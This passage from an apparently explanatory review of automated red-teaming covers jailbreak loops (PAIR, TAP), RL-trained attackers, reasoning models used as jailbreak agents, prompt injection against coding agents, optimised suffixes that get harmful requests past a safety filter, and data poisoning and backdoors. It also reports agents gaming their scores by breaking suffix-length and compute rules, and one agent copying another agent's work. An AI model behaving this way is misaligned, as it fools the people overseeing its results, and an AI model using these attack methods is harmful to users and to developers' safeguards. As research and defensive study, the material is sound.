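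The judge also makes errors. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as their judge because it rarely mistakes a harmless answer for a jailbreak. Checked against human experts, it made that mistake on 7% of harmless answers, but it missed 47% of real jailbreaks. A single false alarm can end a search, but the false alarms are clearly not spread evenly across harmless answers. If each answer had an independent 7% chance of causing one, 90 answers would almost certainly produce at least one, yet one Claude model finished all 100 requests with no recorded jailbreak. Llama Guard presumably handles flat refusals well and errs on borderline answers.

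Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), by Mehrotra and colleagues, extends the same loop into a tree. The attacker writes several variants of each promising prompt, and a judge discards those that have drifted from the original request before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, and only the prompts with the highest-scoring answers go on to the next round. For instance, if the method keeps ten prompts and writes four variants of each, it prunes 40 candidates back to ten. PAIR's parallel loops can't shift attempts from weak prompts to better ones, so a loop that starts with a bad idea uses up its rounds on it.

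*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compared PAIR and TAP with Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation, and PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. All four methods had the same query budget. PAIR and TAP did better overall, but Crescendo and PAP did better on the most robust targets. TAP held up best when the target was much more capable than the attacker.

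It is less clear how much refining prompts contributed in these early methods. Chao and colleagues found PAIR's successes mostly came in the first or second round, and very long runs did worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Panfilov and colleagues swapped the judge in PAIR's loop and kept the attacker fixed. A better judge picked out the best prompt more reliably, but the chance that at least one of 25 prompts worked hardly changed. Both results suggest that PAIR worked largely by making many varied attempts and much less by learning from failed ones.

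### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make outputs with higher numerical rewards more likely. An attacker model's reward is a score for the target's answer. Perez and colleagues used a classifier that rated how toxic the answer was.

Such a reward leads almost directly to mode collapse. If one prompt always works, an attacker that writes only that prompt earns the highest possible average reward, and finding a second would not raise it. This may suit a criminal, who needs only one jailbreak, but it is a serious problem for a developer who wants to find and fix as many weaknesses as possible.

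Beutel and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, measured the collapse. Their target was GPT-4 Turbo, and their attackers were smaller models without safety training, since a safety-trained model may refuse to attack. Their diversity scores are higher when the prompts are less alike, and the style score tries to ignore subject matter:

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
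| Instructions and one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with a "curiosity" bonus for new prompts | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Full method of Beutel and colleagues | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Their method first has a language model generate thousands of different goals for the attacker, each with a yes-or-no question for grading the answer. It then trains the attacker on a product of four rewards:

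R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length

R_success scores the target's answer. R_example rewards staying close to a sample prompt for the goal, which keeps attacks on different goals distinct. R_length penalises long prompts, because an attacker can pad its text to look original. The terms are multiplied, so a high score on one can't make up for a score near zero on another.

R_diversity applies when the attacker writes several prompts in a row for the same goal:

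R_diversity = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier prompt in the row)

The method compares the prompts as vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It first removes the part of each vector that encodes the goal. Without this correction, the attacker could earn the bonus by reusing one trick, such as asking for a satirical article, and changing only the article's topic.

The 79% is the share of attacks after which a general moderation filter flagged the target's answer. When Beutel and colleagues graded the same attacks by the goal-specific questions, only 3% succeeded. The attacker had learned to elicit objectionable answers, but mostly not the specific ones it was supposed to elicit.

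Training worked better on indirect prompt injection, where the goal-specific question was the only measure of success. Beutel and colleagues trained attackers to insert instructions into web pages and tested them on a different channel, the results a model gets from software tools. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker.

The diversity scores are imperfect too. Beutel and colleagues report that prompts from the curiosity method looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their higher score. Diversity is hard to define in a formula, and a trained attacker exploits whatever the reward leaves out.

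### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested whether a reasoning model could jailbreak other models without most of the machinery that PAIR and trained attackers need. A reasoning model works through a problem in a hidden draft before it answers. They gave four such models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) a written instruction to jailbreak another model and let them talk to nine targets for ten turns. The targets could see the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with small talk and escalate gradually.

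The study used 70 harmful requests, on topics ranging from cybercrime to poisons. Three judge models scored every answer from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The researchers also scored 100 of the answers themselves, and their average scores closely matched the judges'.

The headline result is a jailbreak success rate of 97.14%, which is easy to misread. It means that 68 of the 70 requests got the top score at least once across all combinations of attacker and target. Each request had 36 combinations and ten turns in each, so one top score among 360 answers was enough. The share of individual answers with the top score was far lower, ranging from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. (That undersells the attack somewhat, since many turns were small talk or came after the attacker already had what it wanted.)

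Success rates varied widely by target. At least one of the four attackers got a top score on 90% of the requests against DeepSeek-V3, 71% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 61% against GPT-4o, 34% against o4-mini and 33% against Llama 3.1 70B. The rate against Claude 4 Sonnet was 2.86%, or two requests out of 70. An attacker who could choose the target would almost always get an answer.

The attackers differed nearly as much. Across all nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 got a top score on 90% of the requests and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or slipped out of the attacker role and produced arguments for safety. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop after a success, sometimes citing ethical concerns, while Grok 3 Mini kept prompting for more detail.

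In the first of two control experiments, Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests to the targets directly. The average harm score was below 0.5, and even the weakest target gave a top-scoring answer only about 4% of the time. The conversations therefore clearly made a difference, although the direct requests also had far fewer chances to succeed.

The second control replaced the reasoning models with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, and kept the same instructions. Only 4 of 900 answers got the top score, and the average was 0.885, compared with 1.845 for DeepSeek-R1. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential. That seems too strong, because Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model and averaged 0.55, less than the control. The control also tested only one ordinary model, which can't represent all of them. Reasoning probably helps a good deal, but a model also has to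 stay in role and keep its plan hidden.

"Autonomous" also needs some qualification, because people supplied much of the attackers' strategy. The researchers refined the attackers' instructions through extensive testing and included suggested persuasion techniques. The techniques the attackers used, mostly flattery and claims of an educational or hypothetical purpose, largely matched those suggestions. When the researchers gave only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers didn't appear to succeed. However, people had to supply the strategy only once for 2,520 conversations.

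### Attackers that learn from each reply

An attacker given several rounds may succeed more often because it learns from earlier attempts or simply because it gets more tries. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates these two effects. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a model does an office task, such as reviewing code or sorting support tickets, and the attacker controls part of the input. In one, the attacker writes the reply to a paper's reviewers and tries to get the paper accepted. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and keeps its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scores, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones.

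Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, with 945 contests in total:

| Defender | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Stopping the test after one round would have revealed almost nothing wrong with any of them. The success rates were still rising at round 15, so they aren't upper limits. The abstract that Jain and colleagues posted for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives slightly higher rates of 8.3% to 19.0% for the same experiment.

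To isolate the effect of learning, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers the usual history and others none in three scenarios, with 15 attempts each. The attackers with the history won 13 of 36 contests, while those without it won none. The sample is small, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. The result contrasts with the earlier finding that PAIR gained little from extra rounds. Two plausible reasons are that newer models make better use of feedback and that newer targets rarely fall to a first attempt, so there is more to gain from later ones.

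The setting favours the attacker, because a defender without memory can't detect 14 rounds of repeated attempts. In another test on three scenarios, giving the defender memory of the conversation cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. Whether real attackers face a defender with memory depends on the product. Anyone can start over in a new chat window, but an operator can track activity across an account.

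The attacks transferred poorly between models. When Jain and colleagues replayed the prompts from 62 successful contests word for word, the prompts worked again on the same model 67% of the time but on the other two models only 12% of the time. Transfer also depended on which model the prompts came from. Prompts that had worked on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while those that had worked on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Prompts collected on a weak model are therefore a poor test of a strong one, which is a reason to test each model with live attackers.

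Models with similar overall rates can also have very different weaknesses. Opus and GPT-5.4 look about equally robust in the table, but in a larger follow-up, Opus leaked a previous user's password in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In the paper-review scenario, Gemini accepted forged claims of authority in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none.

The scoring is automatic and somewhat arbitrary. In one scenario, the defender loses if a certain account number appears in a list of tasks, even if the task is to investigate a suspicious transfer to that account. Attackers won 108 of the 945 contests under the original rule, and 152 under a broader rule that counts forbidden text anywhere in the output. The defenders also had no real tools, so an attacker could win without causing any harmful action.

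### The capability gap

More capable language models are better at attacking other models and at resisting attacks themselves. Panfilov and colleagues tried to measure how these two effects combine. They ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, using 50 harmful requests and up to 25 attempts at each. They first retrained the 22 attacker models to remove their safety training, so that refusals to take part wouldn't distort the comparison. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

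An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models, which Panfilov and colleagues define as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few points mean more. Success then follows an S-shaped curve:

logit(success rate) = k·δ + b

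The typical target had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. For a target that scores 80% on the exam, the formula gives an attacker a success rate of about 9% if it scores 62%, 31% if it also scores 80%, and 65% if it scores 90%. An attacker therefore succeeds far less often when the target is clearly more capable.

The same curve predicts that an unchanged deployed model becomes easier to break whenever someone releases a stronger model that attackers can use. It also predicts that an attacker that doesn't improve becomes less effective against each new generation of models. Panfilov and colleagues apply the second prediction to people by assigning human red-teamers an exam score of 89.8%, which gives them a predicted success rate of about 11% against a target that scores 95%.

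That forecast is shaky. It treats a person as a language model with a certain exam score, though people can carry a trick from one request to another and invent methods that none of the four attacks use. It is also very sensitive to small differences between high exam scores, because on the logit scale going from 95% to 98% is a bigger step than from 50% to 70%.

Safety training can also make a model much harder to break than its exam scores predict, as with three Llama-2 models and an early Llama 3 model, although Llama-2 also had a reputation for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend again. Hagendorff and colleagues' results for Claude 4 Sonnet likewise suggest that training can matter more than capability, since the same attackers broke other leading models of the time fairly easily.

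Refusals can make a model look less capable as an attacker than it is. In PAIR's tests, GPT-3.5 was a worse attacker than two open models with less safety training, one of them much smaller. In Jain and colleagues' contests, GPT-5.4 won 5% of the time as an attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12% and Opus 4.6 17%, and the researchers note that attackers' refusals limit what the benchmark can find. This limit doesn't apply to someone who removes an open model's safety training, as Panfilov and colleagues did with about 1,500 harmful examples per model.

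General capability may not be the right measure of an attacker. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the exam's social-science subjects than with those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion and understanding psychology, though a multiple-choice exam is only indirect evidence of either. They also cite preliminary evidence from Howe and colleagues (2025) that GCG, which uses no persuasion, succeeds less often on larger models within a family.

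Specialised training is the biggest challenge to the curve. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes attackers with only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models, although their general exam scores would have predicted failure. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may miss such jumps, but note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. A small trained attacker may therefore be dangerous to the model it was trained against but need retraining when the developer releases a new one.

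## AI agents that design attack methods

People designed all the attacks described so far, even those that a computer carried out. They chose the loss functions, worked out how GCG should shortlist its swaps and wrote the instructions for PAIR's attacker. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated. They had broken 13 defences recently published at leading conferences, whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, and no single strategy would have worked on all 13.

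### Searching over known components

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) pointed out that experts who break image defences mostly reuse the same techniques. An expert starts with an existing attack, tunes its settings, tries another loss function, and removes or replaces whatever part of the defence blocks the gradient. Yao and colleagues' tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, automatically searches over combinations of these choices.

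The tool begins by making the model easier to attack. Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression, which rounds values. The tool can delete a layer if its input and output have the same size, or it can keep the layer and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. It tries these changes one by one with a standard attack and keeps the best. It uses the altered model only to compute adversarial images, which it then tests on the real model.

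The best approximation depends on the defence. Treating the layer as if it did nothing worked best for JPEG compression. Against a defence that recodes pixel values in steps, that approximation left the model with 18.5% accuracy, while a small trained network cut accuracy to 3.7%.

The tool then builds a sequence of attacks, usually three. It finds each one as follows:

1. A statistical model proposes 64 attacks, each with an algorithm, a loss function and settings, using the results so far to guess what will work next.
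2. The tool tests each proposal on 100 images and keeps the best quarter.
3. It doubles the number of images, retests the survivors and again keeps the best quarter, until one attack is left.
4. It sets aside the images that this attack breaks and looks for the next attack on the rest.

Yao and colleagues tested the tool on 24 defences. For ten of them, it broke between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the test images than AutoAttack did. For the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's and typically twice as fast. But the two largest gains needed extra computation. For one of these two defences, the tool lowered accuracy only from 64.9% to 63.6% under the usual time limit. With a longer limit, it lowered accuracy to 17.7%, and the resulting attack took more than 14 times as long to run as AutoAttack.

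The tool helped most against unusual defences. On five leading adversarially trained models, it lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. A defence that rejects suspicious images had 77.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, 31.6% under the best hand-made combination of attacks, and 26.9% under a sequence of eight attacks that the tool found.

The search could sometimes make up for a missing component. A known attack cut one defence's accuracy to 0.16%. When Yao and colleagues removed it from the tool's options, the tool found another combination that cut accuracy to 2.31%. They still thought that full automation could not produce truly new attacks and that experts would have to keep adding components.

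### Agents that attack published defences

A language-model agent can read a defence's code and write any attack, so it isn't limited to a list of components. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents do this against 75 image defences. The agent gets a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on the perturbation, and has to return altered versions of the images. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals. Security researchers do the same job when they write papers that break defences, so an agent that scored well would be directly useful to them.

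The benchmark includes 51 real defences, which are research code from 46 papers that Carlini and colleagues found by filtering more than 600,000. Most of the candidate code would not run even after a few hours of work. The other 24 defences come from a Google self-study course, whose creators rewrote published defences to make them short and easy to analyse. These resemble the capture-the-flag puzzles that security professionals train on.

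General-purpose coding agents broke none of the 75 defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that follows the steps a human expert would take, and counted how many of the real defences it got through at each step with Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make the model differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
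| Carry out a many-step attack that breaks the defence | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came before the agent had computed any gradient, so much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. Sixteen of the defences use the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and none of the tested models broke any of them, mainly because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would have been 31% instead of 21%. Other failures had more to do with the attack itself. In one, the agent replaced a blocked gradient with a function that returned the sum of the pixels, which is useless for finding adversarial examples.

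In 2026 *Claudini* still cited the benchmark's best scores as 21% on real defences and 75% on exercises. Those figures come from two different models in the preprint of March 2025. The conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), has newer and higher scores:

| Attacker | Real defences | Exercise-style defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
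| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Success on the exercises was a poor predictor of success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored nearly the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents can probably do considerably better.

Published attacks had already broken some of the real defences, which might have helped models that saw those papers in training. Carlini and colleagues checked this by giving agents the relevant attack paper, and success rates didn't improve much. The agents they tested apparently couldn't make good use of the paper, though a stronger agent might.

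### Rewriting the optimiser

An attack written for one defence may not work against the next, but a better version of GCG would help with every later attack that uses it. *Claudini* had agents search for a better version. Each method they wrote takes a model and a target output and returns a suffix that minimises the token-forcing loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to produce that output.

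The researchers gave the agents 33 methods published from 2019 to 2026, with their code and results. They had removed most of the parts specific to jailbreaking so that all the methods could be compared on the same loss. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main agent and ran the autoresearch loop described earlier.

Every method had the same suffix length and compute budget, measured in arithmetic operations on the model. Without a fixed budget, a method could win simply by trying more suffixes. The researchers also hid some targets from the agent and used them for the final tests, because a method can do well on the targets it was developed on but badly on others.

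In the first experiment, the agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that screens messages for other language models. The suffix had to make the model skip its reasoning and label a harmful message as safe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best of the 33 older methods got 19 of the 40 requests past the filter (47.5%), and the best agent-written method got 32 past (80%).

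The sample is small, but a gap of 13 requests is unlikely to be luck. The researchers chose the best agent-written method by its score on the same 40 requests, which slightly inflates its result, but they chose the best older method the same way. A separate run produced a quite different algorithm. The main results give its success rate as 75%, but an appendix gives 40%, so the 80% figure is safer to rely on.

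In the second experiment, which was unrelated to safety, the agent looked for methods that could force a model to output ten random tokens. Because the tokens were random, a method couldn't succeed by exploiting the target's meaning. The agent had 100 experiments, and the researchers switched it between three small open models whenever progress stalled.

For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the older methods with Optuna, a standard program for optimising settings, using 100 trials for each method. The agent beat the best result of those 2,500 trials with its sixth version, and its 82nd had about a tenth of the loss. On hidden targets, the improvement was much less even:

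| Model | Used in the agent's run | Lowest loss of any older method | Loss of version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | Yes | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 2.01 | 0.77 |

This comparison puts version 82 at a disadvantage, because it picks the best rival separately for each model. Version 82 had an average loss of 1.85 across all five models, while the best single older method averaged 2.51, so "state of the art" here means better on average. But on Llama-2, version 82 did worse than even plain GCG, which had a loss of 4.15, although the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model.

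The researchers then tried the same methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in an untrusted part of its input. Nasr and colleagues had already broken this model with other attacks. In each of 50 tasks, the untrusted part contained an injected instruction and a suffix, and the attack succeeded if the model output a fixed word instead of doing the task. Version 82 succeeded on all 50 tasks, compared with 41 for the best of the tuned older methods. The agent had never worked on this model or on prompt injection.

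Only the algorithm transferred here. It still needed Meta-SecAlign's own gradients to compute a new suffix for each task, unlike attacks that transfer finished suffixes to closed models. The researchers also fed the suffixes to the model directly as token numbers. Some suffixes would turn into different tokens if pasted in as text, so an attacker who could only supply text might succeed less often.

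### Where the improvements came from

Most of the progress came from combining published ideas and tuning their settings. The agent built version 82 from ADC, a 2024 method that starts with a blend of many tokens at each position in the suffix and gradually forces each blend towards a single token. It added a technique, from another 2024 paper, that rescales the gradients inside the network. The agent then made 46 further versions that changed only the settings. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, arrived at the same combination in a separate run.

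New ideas were rare, and most were ways to escape when the search got stuck. For example, one version replaced random tokens in the suffix after a period without progress. Its lowest loss on random targets was 0.37, worse than the 0.12 for version 82. A related idea contributed to the 80% result on the safeguard model. The method behind that result repeatedly alters a few tokens of its best suffix and restarts the search from there, a technique that researchers in other areas of optimisation have used for decades.

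The agents also depended heavily on the library. When the researchers gave Opus 4.6 only GCG to start from, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 methods. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. Even with GCG alone, neither agent was starting from scratch, because both had internet access. Opus found and used another published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

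This dependence shows that the agents were far from inventing the field on their own, but it probably doesn't limit an attacker much. The older methods are public, and so are the code and new attacks from *Claudini*. An agent that can quickly combine methods from a few years of published papers is useful to an attacker even if it produces few new ideas.

### Gaming the score

The agents sometimes lowered the loss without improving the attack. In one experiment on the safeguard model, Opus stopped finding real improvements by about its 95th version. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points, and started each run from the previous run's best suffix, which effectively bypassed the compute budget. The loss on its training request fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but these versions did no better on the hidden requests.

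GPT-5.5 found a neater shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix in the random-target task was longer than the target, so the agent put the target into the starting suffix and let the model repeat it. This is a valid way to lower the loss, and it worked even on hidden targets, but it does not improve the optimiser. The researchers told the agent not to use the shortcut and left the version that used it out of the main comparison. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, that version did worse than the best tuned older method.

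In another run, GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was using the same processors for its own experiments. It looked up that agent's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

In these episodes, people still had to notice the cheating and decide what counted as cheating, so it is not entirely accurate to describe the loop as running without a human. Hidden tests caught some of the cheating automatically, but they would not have caught GPT-5.5's shortcut, which had the lowest test loss of any method in that comparison.

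### How much the results establish

The researchers argue that their results are a lower bound on what research agents can do. This is true in the sense that a demonstration can only establish a minimum, but it remains unclear how much better agents could do with a better set-up.

There are good reasons to expect some improvement. The agents had to judge each idea by a complete attack run, whereas a human researcher would also look at intermediate results and try half-formed ideas. The runs were also cheap, using five graphics processors at a time and subscriptions that cost between $20 and $200. Newer models should be better at research.

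The two best agents ended up with the same algorithm, and the researchers suspect it may be a local optimum for this problem. The task also suited automation unusually well because it had a single number to minimise, quick feedback and a large library of working code. The results provide little evidence about attacks where success is hard to score, such as persuading a model over a long conversation.

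They also apply only to white-box attacks on open models, since the new methods, like GCG, need the target's gradients. The researchers give this as a reason to expect little serious misuse, and say that their attacks are not a large jump in strength. Developers of closed models have white-box access that outsiders lack, so this kind of automation helps their testers more directly than it helps outside attackers. Both sides can use it on open models.

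The researchers also want autoresearch to become the minimum test for any new defence. That seems reasonable, because it takes few resources and its attacks were much stronger than the untuned older methods on the safeguard model. But a defence that passes may still fall to an attack the agent didn't find.

### Agents that attack other agents

An agent can also do attack research without access to the target's weights. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop to look for weaknesses in Claude Code and Codex, two programs that let a language model edit files and run commands on a computer. Their system writes attack messages and hostile documents rather than optimisers. It also tries to work out why each attack succeeds so that it can reuse the explanation.

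Mao and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex with three other companies' models (MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own. They also switched off the prompts that ask a person to approve risky actions, and ran everything in isolated containers. This setup differs somewhat from what most customers use, so the results don't measure how often such attacks would succeed against, for example, Claude Code with a Claude model and a user who checks what it does.

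The attacker could see the task, the available tools, any exposed files and the target's responses, but not the model's internals, private instructions or safety logic. In some tests it played the user and sent several messages. In others it could change only something the target would read, such as a web page or a tool's output.

Each round of the loop starts with a hypothesis about a weakness and an observation that would refute it. For example, one hypothesis was that the target treats a claim to own an account as proof of permission, which would be refuted if the target checked who the owner was. Another agent writes the attack only after the hypothesis is set, so the system can't make up an explanation after a success. A further agent then compares the target's actions with the hypothesis and marks it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

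A hypothesis enters the final collection only if it has at least three confirmations, at least one successful attack among them, and a high enough confidence score:

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

A weakness with three confirmations and one refutation scores 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough, but a second refutation lowers the score to 4/7, or 0.57, which is too low. Mao and colleagues collected 117 weaknesses this way, with 574 confirmations and 85 refutations. The most common kind was a false claim of authorisation, followed by harm split across several steps, such as a series of routine-looking edits that together remove a security check.

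For the final test, the system had one attempt at each of a set of new tasks, with no feedback. The judges came from three existing benchmarks, so Mao and colleagues did not define success themselves. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods. A useful further comparison is with the attacks that the benchmarks' creators had published, which Mao and colleagues simply replayed. These averages cover both programs and all three models:

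| Benchmark | Published attacks, replayed | Best other automated method | *Agent Hacks Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 60.0% | 60.2% | 76.1% |
| AgentDyn | 8.0% | 6.3% | 22.6% |
| DTap | 42.9% | 38.1% | 42.2% |

Replaying the published attacks worked 37.0% of the time overall, better than any of the other automated methods. On DTap, it even did slightly better than the new system.

Part of the new system's lead also seems to come from a stronger attacker model. It used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its research, while the other methods generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. When Mao and colleagues ran their system with Qwen too, against DeepSeek, it tied with the best rival on AgentHazard at 70.0% and led by only about one percentage point on DTap. It kept a clear lead on AgentDyn, with 33.9% compared with 23.2%. (This comparison leaves out AutoRISE, which had been the strongest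 rival overall.)

The explanations transferred fairly well between models. Attacks based on weaknesses found in one model were, on average, 88% as successful against another model as attacks based on weaknesses found in the target itself. By comparison, Jain and colleagues found that prompts replayed word for word on other models succeeded only 12% of the time, though the experiments differ in many ways. The explanations probably transferred better because the system keeps only the underlying idea and writes a new attack for each task. But ideas from DTap succeeded only 7.7% of the time on AgentDyn.

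The ethics statement in *Agent Hacks Agents* describes the sandboxing but doesn't mention notifying any of the companies whose products or models the attacks worked on. Mao and colleagues did write a patch for each kind of weakness, such as a check for authorisation before a privileged action. Together, the patches cut the attack success rate on AgentHazard from 76% to 35%. This test replayed attacks written before the patches existed, so an attacker who adapted to the patches might well do better.

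## Poisoned training data and its automated production

The attacker in the last section could send a message, watch what the target did and adjust. A poisoner has to commit to the data before training starts and may wait months to find out whether it worked. So the poisoner needs either a way to predict how the data will affect training, or poison that works reliably enough that prediction hardly matters. Researchers studying image classifiers mostly worked on prediction, while those studying language models have mostly looked for reliable poisons.

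### A search with training inside it

Let D be the developer's clean data, P the poison and θ the model's weights. The attacker's problem has two levels:

choose P to minimise L_attack(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L_train(θ; D ∪ P)

The lower level is ordinary training on the clean data plus the poison, P. At the upper level, the attacker chooses P. L_attack measures how far the trained model is from doing what the attacker wants, such as labelling one particular photograph of a dog as "cat". The attacker usually also has to keep P small and inconspicuous.

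An attacker can calculate the poisoned data exactly for a very simple model, such as one that learns only the average of its training values. If the clean data are 99 copies of the number 10, adding one poisoned value p makes the average (990 + p)/100, so p = 110 raises the average from 10 to 11. A neural network has no such formula. The attacker would have to train the network again to see the effect of a slight change to a poisoned image. If training takes a day and the search for the right poisoned data takes 1,000 steps, the attack takes almost three years.

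Researchers therefore thought the problem intractable for deep networks and relied on hand-made rules of thumb, according to Huang and Geiping (2020), in *MetaPoison*. Their own method unrolls a short stretch of training. It takes a partly trained network with weights θ₀ and carries out a training step on data that include the poison:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α · ∇L_train(θ₀; D ∪ P)

Here α is the step size. Since θ₁ is an explicit function of P, the attacker can differentiate L_attack(θ₁) with respect to every poisoned pixel and improve the poison. Repeating this with networks at different stages of training keeps the poison from depending on any one network. Poison made for one network also worked on others whose design and training settings the attacker didn't know. Huang and Geiping used this method to poison models trained through Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its internals.

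Gradient matching, from Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, is a cheaper approximation. Let g_P be the gradient of the training loss on the poison and g_A the gradient of the attacker's loss. A training step on the poison moves the weights by −α · g_P, which changes the attacker's loss by roughly −α · (g_A · g_P). The attacker therefore wants the two gradients to point the same way, and adjusts the poisoned images to minimise

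1 − (g_A · g_P) / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_P‖)

This is 0 when the gradients align perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. When they align, each training step on the poisoned images also moves the developer's network towards the attacker's goal. The attacker can compute both gradients on their own network, without retraining it after each change to the poison.

Geiping reports the first poisoning method to make modern networks, trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset, misclassify a chosen image. The attack altered a small fraction of the training images in ways people could hardly see. The poisoned images kept their correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

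An attacker who wants a lot of poisoned data could train a generator network to produce it, much as AdvGAN produces adversarial images. The generator's training signal would be the victim model's loss after training on the generated data, so this approach also has to approximate the lower-level problem (training the victim).

### Nightshade

Nightshade is a tool that poisons images for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work. Researchers at the University of Chicago described it in 2023 and later released it as a free program. It can change a picture of a dog so that a person still sees a dog, but an image generator trained on it learns something closer to a cat.

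It avoids the lower-level problem by attacking a part of the image generator that usually stays fixed during training. This part, the feature extractor F, turns a picture into a list of numbers. For an artist's picture x of a dog and a reference picture a of a cat, Nightshade looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

distance(F(x + δ), F(a))

while keeping the visible difference between x and x + δ below a limit. The developer's model then trains on the features of a cat with a caption about a dog. The designers reported that fewer than 100 such pictures could spoil a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open model. That number can be small because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing.

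People who use Nightshade apply it to pictures they own, and a developer can avoid the poison by leaving those pictures out of the training data. Its protection against developers who use the pictures anyway is uncertain, because the perturbation is suited to a particular kind of feature extractor and may be less effective with another. In 2025 other researchers presented LightShed, a program that learns to recognise pictures treated with Nightshade and remove the perturbation.

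### Language models that write the poison

Attackers can poison text data without using gradients, because a model fine-tuned on enough examples of a behaviour will usually learn it. The hard part is making the examples look normal. Many early backdoors used a rare word as the trigger and inserted it into sentences where it made no sense.

AutoPoison, from 2023, had a language model write the examples. The attacker gives the model an ordinary instruction plus an extra order, such as to mention a certain brand, then deletes the order and keeps the instruction and the answer. The resulting pair reads well because the answer really does respond to the instruction. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, object that AutoPoison still depends on fixed templates or hand-made triggers. In their own system a person specifies a topic, a type of trigger and the behaviour it should set off,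 and an agent does the rest:

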